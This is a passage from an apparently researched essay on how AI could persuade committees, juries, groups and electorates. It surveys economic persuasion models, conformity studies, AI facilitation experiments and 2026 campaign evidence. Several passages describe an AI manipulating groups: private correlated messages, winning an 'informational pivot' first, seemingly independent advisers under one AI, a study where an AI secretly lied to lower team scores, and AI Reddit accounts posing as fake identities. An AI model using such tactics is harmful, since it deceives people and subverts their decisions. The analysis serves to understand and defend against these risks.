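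People may also dislike voting for something they think is wrong, even when their vote doesn't matter. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes in which members are personally worse off if they vote for the persuader's proposal, some more than others. Private messages still help the persuader, who relies most on the members who lose least to vote for a bad proposal. However, the paper also shows that approval can't be certain unless at least one member, deciding alone, would have approved without any persuasion. So recording each member's vote may protect the group even when that vote is unlikely to be decisive.

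*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) models a large election in which a persuader can get almost any outcome it wants by sending voters private messages that are correlated with each other. The model assumes that voters have some information of their own and that the persuader doesn't know any individual's preferences. Without a persuader, the electorate chooses as it would if everyone knew the truth, because individual errors cancel out. Extra information doesn't change this if it is public, or if each voter's message is independent of the others'.

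The persuader makes voters choose the wrong policy by sending everyone the truth nearly always, but occasionally sending almost everybody an uninformative message and a few people the opposite of the truth. Voters who care only about cases in which their vote decides the election expect a close result to be more likely when most people have learned nothing. They conclude that, if their vote matters, their own message is probably false, so they vote against it even though it is nearly always true.

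In a numerical example, 11 voters choose the persuader's preferred policy 93% of the time. In another with 199 voters, the persuader almost always succeeds even though 40% of them simply vote for what they believe. But Heese and Lauermann also prove that the same messages can lead a large electorate to the right policy if voters expect each other to behave differently. The theorem shows that manipulation is possible, but not that it is likely. I give it little weight as a forecast of AI's influence on elections, since few people would consider what a tie would imply and then vote against a message they have good reason to believe. For most committees, the 75% and 90% limits for members who vote for what they believe seem more realistic.

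### When members have different standards or interests

Members may also differ in how much evidence they need. Suppose three judges require 40%, 50% and 60% confidence in guilt, and all see the same evidence. The voting rule then determines which judge the prosecutor has to convince:

| Votes needed | Judge who matters | Success rate | Share of convicted who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The most lenient (40%) | 75% | 40% |
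| Two | The middle one (50%) | 60% | 50% |
| Three | The strictest (60%) | 50% | 60% |

A stricter voting rule makes approval rarer but forces the persuader to provide better evidence. For public messages, Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Persuading voters* that no member is worse off under unanimity than under any weaker rule if all members agree on which circumstances make a proposal better or worse and would all vote the same way if they knew the truth.

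When members' interests conflict, even an honest public message can lead a majority to approve something that hurts everyone on average. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a proposal will benefit one of three voters by 1.1 units and harm the other two by 1 unit each. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who benefits. With no further information, everyone expects to lose 0.3 units and votes against it. If everyone knew who would benefit, the two losers would vote it down.

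But suppose the persuader truthfully names only one loser. Each of the other two voters now has an even chance of gaining 1.1 units or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so both vote in favour. The proposal always passes, even though every voter expected to lose from it before the announcement. An AI could do this to a board without lying or sending any private messages. Giving each member a veto would prevent this, because the named loser would use it.

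Requiring unanimity protects a group less if the persuader can bundle the members' concerns. Suppose one regulator cares only about a project's safety and another only about its cost. Each aspect has an independent 30% chance of being good, and each regulator approves if they are at least 50% sure that their own aspect is good. If each sees evidence only about that aspect, the persuader can persuade each regulator 60% of the time, and both 36% of the time.

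Suppose the persuader can instead make one recommendation based on both aspects. Of 100 projects, 9 are good in both respects, 42 in exactly one and 49 in neither. The persuader recommends the 51 that are good in at least one respect and 9 of the other 49. Safety is good in 30 of these 60 projects, and cost is good in 30, so both regulators approve all 60. With three regulators, the same approach raises the success rate from 22% to 49%.

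In Bardhi and Guo's model of a group that needs unanimity, adding another member never helps the persuader. It doesn't hinder the persuader either if all members would benefit from exactly the same projects and the new member is no stricter than the strictest existing one. In that case, the persuader does as well as if it faced the strictest member alone. Bardhi and Guo also prove that the strictest member never does worse when members get separate evidence about their own concerns.

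### Winning over key members first

Committee members often don't read the evidence and rely on a colleague who has. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who decides which members get a detailed report on a proposal that any member can veto. A member who makes the effort to read the report learns whether they would benefit from the proposal.

Suppose a member gains 1 unit from a good proposal, loses 1 from a bad one, and loses 0.1 by reading the report. Without a report, a member deciding alone would approve if at least 50% sure of benefiting. With one, they would read it if between 10% and 90% sure, refuse without reading it if less sure, and approve without reading it if more sure.

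Ann thinks she has a 40% chance of benefiting from a proposal, and Ben thinks he has a 30% chance. Any proposal that benefits Ben also benefits Ann. If Ann reads the report and approves, Ben's chance of benefiting rises to 30/40, or 75%, and he approves without reading it. The sponsor succeeds 40% of the time by convincing only Ann. If their interests were unrelated, her approval wouldn't change Ben's estimate, so both would have to read the report, and the sponsor would succeed only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

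An enthusiastic ally can be less useful than a mildly sceptical one. If Ann were 95% sure of benefiting, she would approve without reading the report, so her approval would not reassure Ben. He would have to read it himself, and the sponsor's chance would fall from 40% to 30%.

Adding a member can even help the sponsor. Suppose Carol has only an 8% chance of benefiting from a proposal, so she would neither approve it nor read a report on it. Now add Dan, who has a 15% chance and benefits whenever Carol does. He will read the report, and his approval raises her chance to 8/15, or 53%, which is enough for her to approve. The sponsor's chance rises from zero to 15%, even though a second person now has a veto. This differs from Bardhi and Guo's result because examining evidence takes no effort in their model.

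The best person to persuade first is therefore often someone who is reasonably friendly to the proposal but whose approval is still credible enough to win over the others, rather than the person who is hardest to convince or has the deciding vote. Caillaud and Tirole call this person the "informational pivot". An AI that wanted to persuade a cabinet might do best to start with a respected, open-minded adviser. If colleagues defer to that adviser, the adviser would be a single point of failure, as in the table of members who think alike.

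### When members compare messages

Private messages are risky for the persuader because group members can talk to each other. In the two-vote scheme with three identical judges, all three always receive incriminating evidence when the defendant is guilty. If the judges share their evidence and one of them has evidence of innocence, they know the defendant is innocent. This prevents all 45 wrongful convictions and lowers the prosecutor's success rate from 75% to 30%, half of what the prosecutor could have achieved by showing everyone the same evidence.

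If the judges compare notes with probability x, the prosecutor's success rate is 75 − 45x percent, which beats the 60% from public evidence only if x is below one third. If the prosecutor misleads only a bare majority of a very large group, the success rate is roughly 90 − 60x percent, so private messages beat public evidence if x is below one half. But a large group has more people who might talk, and a bare majority fails if even one of its members changes their vote. If the prosecutor misleads 51 of 101 judges, two judges chosen at random have about a 50% chance of holding contradictory evidence. Misleading 60 judges instead would give the prosecutor spare votes, but it would lower the success rate from 89% to about 80% even if nobody talked.

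Comparing notes also defeats what Caillaud and Tirole call "constructive ambiguity", in which the sponsor keeps members unsure whether a colleague has checked the proposal. Suppose two members each have a 40% chance of benefiting, which rises to 75% if the other benefits. The sponsor secretly gives the report to one of them, to the other or to neither, each a third of the time. A member without the report approves because the other may have read it. The proposal then passes 60% of the time, compared with 40% if the sponsor openly gives the report to one member.

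If the two ask each other before the vote whether they have read the report, they reject the proposal when neither has, and the sponsor's success rate falls to 27%. Requiring someone to say aloud who has checked the evidence would have the same effect, without anyone having to get better at spotting manipulation.

Talking to each other doesn't always help members resist persuasion. Members with conflicting interests may hide or distort what they know, and Bardhi and Guo point out that members may all ignore what the others say and vote based on their own messages. When the vote must be unanimous, it makes no difference in their model whether the messages are public or private, because the persuader already has to convince everyone at once. A persuader who expects members to compare messages can also send them all the same one, so that they find no contradictions. If the members are equally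 hard to convince and want the same thing, persuading all of them is then no harder than persuading one.

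## What happens when real groups are persuaded?

Real groups are good at rejecting an answer that a member can prove wrong. They are much worse at resisting an apparent majority or noticing a fact that only one member knows. AI has often changed how human groups talk and has sometimes improved their decisions. In one experiment, it shifted real money between charities without anyone telling it to. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can get a human group to make a serious decision of the AI's choosing.

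### When the better argument wins

The best evidence that groups resist bad reasoning comes from a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but the 4 fits the rule whatever letter is behind it.

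In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this kind of puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If groups succeeded only when at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% of them would have solved it (1 − 0.91⁵ is 38%, and 1 − 0.91⁶ is 43%). Discussion therefore probably led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

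Mercier and Sperber explain such results with their argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved to reason mainly to convince others and to judge what others tell them. People look for reasons to support what they already think but are more demanding about other people's reasons. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) describes this as a division of labour, in which each person builds the case for one side and the others check it. This division works only if the members disagree and all want to find the truth.

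This makes a group harder to fool than we would calculate by treating its members' votes as independent, because a member who spots a flaw can change everyone's vote. But one member with a convincing argument can also win over the rest, wherever the argument came from. The protection is strongest when a member can demonstrate the right answer, which isn't always possible; nobody can prove at a board meeting, for example, that a merger will work.

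Group members may also check each other less well if they have all consulted the same AI beforehand. De Jong and colleagues suggest that people form their own ideas first and only then use an AI to sharpen and challenge them, but they have not tested this.

### Pressure to agree

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will sometimes agree with a group that is plainly wrong. He asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone were almost always right. Asch put each of the other participants in a group of actors, who all gave the same wrong answer on most rounds. On those rounds, these participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

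The number of actors mattered only up to a point:

| Actors giving the wrong answer | Rounds on which the participant agreed |
|---|---|
| One | 4% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 32% |
| More than three | Little further increase |

When one other person gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell when that person gave a different wrong answer, so the ally helped partly by breaking the group's agreement. Participants also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. Many had evidently not changed their minds and just didn't want to disagree aloud. That reluctance is enough for a persuader if the group votes by a show of hands, but a secret ballot would remove much of the pressure.

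The effect also appears in other countries and later decades. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since Asch's time and was higher in countries with more collectivist cultures. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it only to 25%. When political statements replaced the lines, people followed the group 38% of the time.

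People also conform more to members of their own group. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. When the paper tested AI models instead of people, the same change raised conformity only from 13.3% to 16.7%. This difference is a good reason not to treat groups made only of AI models as evidence about humans. The same caution applies to *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a hidden-role game. Only 20 of its games included a human, who played with seven AI models.

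Requiring unanimity protects a group from persuasion much less than it seems to, because people tend to conform to the majority. In the 1960s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American criminal trials and found that when the first ballot was split, the majority's verdict prevailed about nine times in ten. If an AI had a 90% chance of persuading each of twelve jurors, and the jurors didn't influence each other, it would persuade all twelve only 28% of the time. But it would almost always have a majority on the first ballot. If that majority then prevailed as often as the majorities in the study did, the AI would get the verdict it wanted about 90% of the time.

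This estimate is rough. Real majorities usually form because the evidence favours one side, and that evidence also helps them win over the holdouts. In addition, the jurors reported their first ballots from memory after the trial.

### When discussion makes a group worse

People who lean the same way tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three subjects, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, even when members gave them anonymously.

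Discussion can lead a group to a more extreme position than any of its members held beforehand. In an earlier study of more than 500 mock juries, Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found that 27% awarded at least as much money as their most generous member had wanted before discussion. One explanation is that when a group leans one way, its members hear mostly arguments for that side. Members may also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else.

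A persuader might therefore need only to nudge most members slightly in its direction before they meet, since the discussion would then move them further the same way. But polarisation isn't inevitable. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which give people balanced briefings and trained moderators, opinions have not drifted to extremes as consistently.

Groups also fail to use what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that many of the facts favouring this candidate were each known to only one member, 18% did. The members still had all the information between them, but they mostly discussed what they all knew already, and each tended to mention facts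 that supported their own first choice.

Researchers call this a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

This matters for an AI that sends members different private messages. In theory, the scheme fails once members compare their messages, but to do that they would have to volunteer something that nobody else has mentioned, which is what these groups did least. Members might be more likely to bring up a direct contradiction between two messages than a dull fact about a candidate, because it is more striking, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

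### An AI that addresses the whole group

An AI could influence a group by addressing it openly, by posing as one or more of its members, or by persuading one member who then persuades the rest. Experiments have covered the first route best. Those with disguised AIs have mainly tested conversational style, and no experiment seems to have traced an AI's influence through one persuaded member to a group's decision.

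The best-known early system was the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall support. Members then criticised this statement, and the AI revised it.

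In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, so the AI changed members' views as well as producing text they liked. But its developers built it to find wording that a group would endorse, not to lead groups to a conclusion chosen in advance. A persuader might use the same method to find which of the statements a group would accept best suits its own goal.

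Later researchers put AI into live discussions, with mixed results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. They divided the facts among the members so that each would initially favour the second-best city. Some groups had no help, some read a reminder to share information, and others had a human or AI facilitator who encouraged everyone to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. The AI facilitator, GPT-4o, got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on which city the groups chose.

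Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. The success rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

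Part of this improvement may come from groups agreeing more often rather than judging better. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote more than fourfold and the odds of a correct vote 2.7-fold. Even groups with a shared AI facilitator mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7 without AI.

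The members' starting positions may explain why AI facilitation helped in the hiring task but not in the city task. In the hiring task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the members had a reason to question each other. In the city task, they all began with the same wrong favourite. If so, AI facilitation helps a divided group more than one that agrees on the wrong answer. But the experiments also used different models, group sizes and instructions, so we can't be sure.

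*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a supposedly neutral AI facilitator can influence a group's decision. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between three charities, and then each member proposed a split. The researchers distributed $7,200 based on these proposals. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, neither of the two kinds of AI facilitator significantly affected how much the members agreed. Agreement was already high without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement.

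But the facilitators did change where the money went. The share that participants gave to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was 33%, and the larger change was about a sixth of that. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. They suspect that the AI made members' unusual proposals seem more official by restating them.

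Participants mostly preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet messages were no more evenly divided among members than before. A group's satisfaction with an AI facilitator is therefore a poor test of whether the facilitator is steering the group.

An AI that is open about being an AI may also change what people discuss without changing what they decide. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added missing arguments to conversations about AI in healthcare, which broadened the range of arguments even when people knew the bot was an AI. That could help a group reason well, but a persuader could choose which missing arguments to add.

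### An AI with a hidden goal

The closest test of an AI working against a human group is a trivia game. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, players divided points between each other's answers and the AI's, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. It then secretly began trying to lower the team's score.

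The AI used a model of how players' trust changed to decide when to lie. When it lied, if the team's most accurate player so far was wrong on the question, it backed that player's answer, which the others already had some reason to believe. The lies lowered the teams' scores, although any adviser that became less accurate would have lowered them somewhat. Players also gave the AI fewer points as they saw it fail.

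This is evidence that an AI can harm a group's decisions while openly taking part. It is weak evidence about more important choices, because players had only a trivia score at stake and learned the right answer after every round. A board that approves a bad plan may not discover the mistake for years, so it would have less chance to learn to distrust its adviser.

### An AI that poses as a member

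People are bad at recognising an AI teammate. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people joined three-person text chats without being told that some of their teammates might be AI. Each group spent ten minutes ranking items for surviving a plane crash in the snow, discussing an ethical dilemma or writing creatively. Afterwards, participants identified only 31% of the AIs and mistook 28% of the humans for AIs.

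A related analysis, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that software could tell AIs from humans with high accuracy by how they wrote. People relied on signs such as speed and fluency, which were only weakly related to who was an AI. An organisation could therefore do better by using software to check its chats than by asking staff to be vigilant, at least until someone trains an AI to evade the software.

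The AIs in these groups were either supportive or contrarian. In groups with two humans and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered members' sense that they could speak freely by about 0.7 standard deviations and the quality of the discussion by about 0.9. A supportive AI raised the quality by about 0.6. Members' recognising the AI did not account for these effects.

The AIs had much less effect on how well people did the task afterwards, with no clear difference in most comparisons. The main exception was the survival ranking, where people who had worked with one other human and a contrarian AI improved more than people in all-human groups. This suggests that an AI teammate can make people think even when it is unpleasant. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) similarly reports that supportive AIs encouraged groups to combine ideas, while contrarian ones led them to test claims against evidence.

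These experiments show that a disguised AI can change a conversation, but not whether it could win a vote, because the researchers told the AIs how to talk and gave them no decision to promote. Asch's actors did promote chosen answers, and participants agreed with them about a third of the time, even though they could see the answers were wrong. An AI that controlled several accounts in an online meeting might produce a similar majority without hiring anyone. But it would struggle to do this in a cabinet or on a small board, where the members know each other and meet in person.

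### Several AIs and one person

A majority can pressure people even if they know it consists of machines. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, using the same arguments in each case. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.5 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.2 points away.

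Five agents did not persuade people more than three did, and some participants moved further from the agents' position. On one of the two issues, the number of agents made no detectable difference. The extra agents seemed to influence people through social pressure, since people did not report finding them more informative. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied questions with right answers. Participants made a prediction, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, then saw the advice of one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The table gives the results for panels of three:

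| Prediction | Switched to the panel's answer: all agree | Switched: one dissents | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: all agree | Kept it: one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When one of the three AIs dissented, people switched answers about half as often and were much more likely to stick to a right answer. A single ally had a similar effect in Asch's conformity experiments. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether the AIs agreed, so the questions on which all three agreed may have differed in other ways.

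Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, too. Each AI was right 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 93% of the time when all three agreed (0.343 / 0.370), but the majority would have been right only 70% of the time when they split two to one. A persuader could exploit this reasoning by running three advisers that seem independent but are controlled by the same AI, so their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion.

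A fellow listener can also weaken a persuader's effect. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes a Japanese experiment on healthy eating in which a companion AI that was never convinced reduced people's attitude change by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with having no companion. People's attitudes changed more with a companion that was convinced than with one that wasn't, but not detectably more than with no companion. So an AI persuader may gain little from adding a fake convert, and its target may gain more from a companion that keeps objecting.

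### One member who persuades the rest

If an AI first persuaded a key member of a group, as in the economic models, that person's colleagues might never interact with the AI, so warnings and labels about it would not reach them.

There is evidence for the first step, changing individuals' opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people, in which 59% of those who talked with a chatbot that opposed their view changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one. But we can't tell from this whether the people who changed their opinion would have gone on to convince anyone else.

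Older research on how minorities influence groups suggests that the second step depends on the kind of question. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues had two actors in groups of six insist that blue slides were green. The four real participants agreed only 8% of the time, and 1% when the actors were inconsistent. On American juries, the minority on the first ballot seldom prevailed. A persuaded member who simply holds firm will therefore usually fail to win over the rest of the group.

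That member is much more likely to persuade the others if they can check the argument for themselves, as in the card puzzle, or if they have not yet made up their minds. They would then be judging the argument rather than its source. If the argument rested on evidence that the AI had faked, careful reasoning would not protect them unless one of them checked where the evidence came from.

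## Has AI persuasion moved whole populations so far?

There is no good evidence that AI messages have changed the result of an election or shifted the opinions of a whole country. This seems to be mainly because few people choose to talk with a persuasive AI, rather than because it fails to persuade those who do. But the evidence is too crude to rule out a shift of one or two percentage points, which is enough to change the result of some elections. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the assistants that hundreds of millions of people already consult.

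Unlike jurors or board members, most members of the public never discuss a decision together. A persuader has to get the attention of a great many of them, but it doesn't have to win over any particular one.

### From one conversation to an electorate

We can estimate how many people a campaign moves by multiplying four numbers:

people moved = audience × reach × effect per conversation × share that lasts.

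The audience is everyone the persuader tries to contact, and reach is the share of them who read its messages or talk with it. The effect is the share of those people who change sides, and the last number is the share of those changes that persist until the vote. Laboratory experiments measure the effect and sometimes how long it lasts, but they don't measure reach, because researchers pay people to take part.

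In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns had AI chatbots text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The chatbots use campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, though only some of them try to change voters' minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

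Suppose a campaign like that texts a million voters. To get from replies to votes, we need several assumptions:

- Everyone who gets a text votes, and the text has no effect on people who don't reply.
- Each reply leads to a full conversation with somebody as persuadable as a typical participant in a study.
- The conversation wins over 10 of every 100 people who reply, all of whom would otherwise have voted for the opponent. This is generous if voters already know the candidates well.
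- A third of these converts stay converted until election day, which is roughly how much of the effect survived in the election experiments.

The campaign then gains 1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.10 × 1/3, or about 570 votes. The opponent loses the same number, so the gap between them changes by about 1,130 votes, or 0.11 percentage points. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Votes gained per million texted |
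|---|---|
| None | 570 |
| Only the 15% of repliers who stay engaged can be persuaded | 85 |
| The AI is twice as persuasive | 1,130 |
| The effect doesn't fade | 1,700 |
| Everyone replies | 33,000 |

Even an AI that permanently converted everyone who replied would gain only 17,000 votes, about half what the ordinary AI would gain if everyone replied. The ordinary AI's real gain is probably lower than 570, since the people who answer a campaign's texts likely include many who already support the candidate and some who only want to be rude.

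The 1.7% doesn't seem unusually low. Before an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group called Defend Our Courts had a virtual assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that one vendor claimed reply rates of 5% to 10%, but also that 2.5 million texts had led to only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both rates could be true if each voter got several texts.

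### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, the party that used them most should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertisements, so they should have beaten their polls, but they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

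Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Total spending on advertising passed $7 billion before the end of October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Known AI advertisements therefore accounted for less than 3% of spending, and any effect they had would be hard to separate from that of the other advertisements.

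These AI advertisements also differ from the AI conversations that did so well in experiments, because a viewer can't ask them questions or raise an objection. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified them by searching for news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI. This method misses some AI advertisements, and the ones it finds are mostly ordinary advertisements made with AI tools. Earlier research found that campaign advertisements barely move voters whoever makes them, so we would expect little effect from these even if an AI in conversation were extremely persuasive.

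The polls are also a poor test because they can only miss a swing that happens after pollsters finish their interviews. By early September, campaigns had spent nearly $80 million on the AI advertisements that researchers had identified. The final polls would have included any change of opinion those advertisements had caused by then.

The polling error doesn't seem to have much to do with changed minds either. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polls by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. He attributes most of this to pollsters misjudging who would vote. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. About 9% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters in that group planned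 to vote for a Democrat, and a large survey of voters found that 7% of Trump's 2024 voters who turned out did so. Morris accepts that his check would miss Trump voters who switched sides and were less willing to answer surveys.

If he is right, the error mostly reflects who voted, so it is weak evidence of whether either party persuaded anyone. Suppose AI advertisements gained the Republicans one point in the last few weeks of the campaign. Without them, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 4.5 points instead of 3.5, and nobody could have detected the advertisements' effect from the polling error.

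Other differences between the parties make the results even harder to interpret. The polls missed by almost 10 points in Georgia's Senate race and by about 9 in North Carolina's. But Republicans had largely stopped advertising in both states, and Democrats paid for 93% of late spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats also tried to turn the AI advertisements against the Republicans, presenting the ads as the work of a party that didn't care about the truth. A backlash could therefore have hidden some successful persuasion.

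Texas best supports Tadepalli's argument. Republicans still paid for about two thirds of late advertising there, and the Democrat, James Talarico, was among the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes (fake videos of real people). He won, and beat his polls by about 9 points. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

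The midterm results therefore make it unlikely that AI advertisements gave the Republicans a huge advantage, such as ten points nationwide. They are compatible with no effect, a small gain or a small loss. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of AI conversations, because so few voters talked with a campaign's AI.

### What randomized campaign experiments can detect

Political scientists can measure a campaign's effect better with randomized experiments than by comparing polls with results. The campaign picks at random which voters to contact, and researchers later compare them with voters it didn't contact. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 such experiments on contact by post, telephone, doorstep visit and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in an American general election was zero.

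Human campaigners did better in primaries and votes on single issues, where people can't simply follow their party. Contact early in a general election could also change minds, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. These results suggest that even an AI several times as persuasive as a canvasser won't achieve much in a contest where canvassers achieve almost nothing.

Longer conversations on other subjects have done better. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people among voters in Miami for at least three months. The canvassers asked people to recall times when others had judged them for being different. So conversation can have lasting effects outside a laboratory, at least among people who agree to talk.

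None of the campaigns that used AI texting in 2026 seems to have published a comparison of this kind. A simple comparison would need too many people to be practical. In the example above, texting changed the votes of 0.057% of the people who got a text. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to know the votes of about 12 million people in each group.

Researchers would have a much easier task if they waited until voters replied, and then randomly gave some a persuasive conversation and others a neutral one. The expected difference on election day would be 3.3 points, and about 3,500 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The campaign in the example would have 17,000 replies, although many of those people would not answer a survey afterwards. Researchers would then have to multiply the result by the reply rate to estimate the effect on the electorate.

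### Influence operations

Governments and political consultants have also used AI in secret. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes an automated call that faked President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary, and Russian attempts to interfere in an American election with AI-generated material. A persuader can also use fake accounts to invent a crowd of supporters, which could add the kind of social pressure that simulated majorities exert in experiments.

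So far, most influence operations that use AI seem to have had trouble finding an audience. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (an operation that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (one that provokes a change of policy or violence). Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

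This is good evidence that cheap, fluent text doesn't attract readers by itself. It is weaker evidence about what such operations can achieve at their best. OpenAI can only report the ones it has caught, and a careful operator could run an openly available model on its own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see it. The scale also measures how far a message spreads rather than how many minds it changes. A post could spread widely without persuading anyone, or reach only the few dozen officials who mattered and persuade them.

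In a more recent example from Tadepalli, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

### The Reddit experiment

The clearest success outside a laboratory comes from an experiment that was conducted unethically. For about four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any comment that changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. For some of these comments, another AI first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

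In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. According to Linch, that put the AI at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the forum and placed them at about the 78th percentile. So here AI seems to have done better in the real world than in the laboratory. But the two tests measured different things, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the forum's users judged whether their own views had changed.

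Lying may have helped the accounts persuade people. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks the lying makes the result more realistic, because someone using AI for harmful persuasion would lie too.

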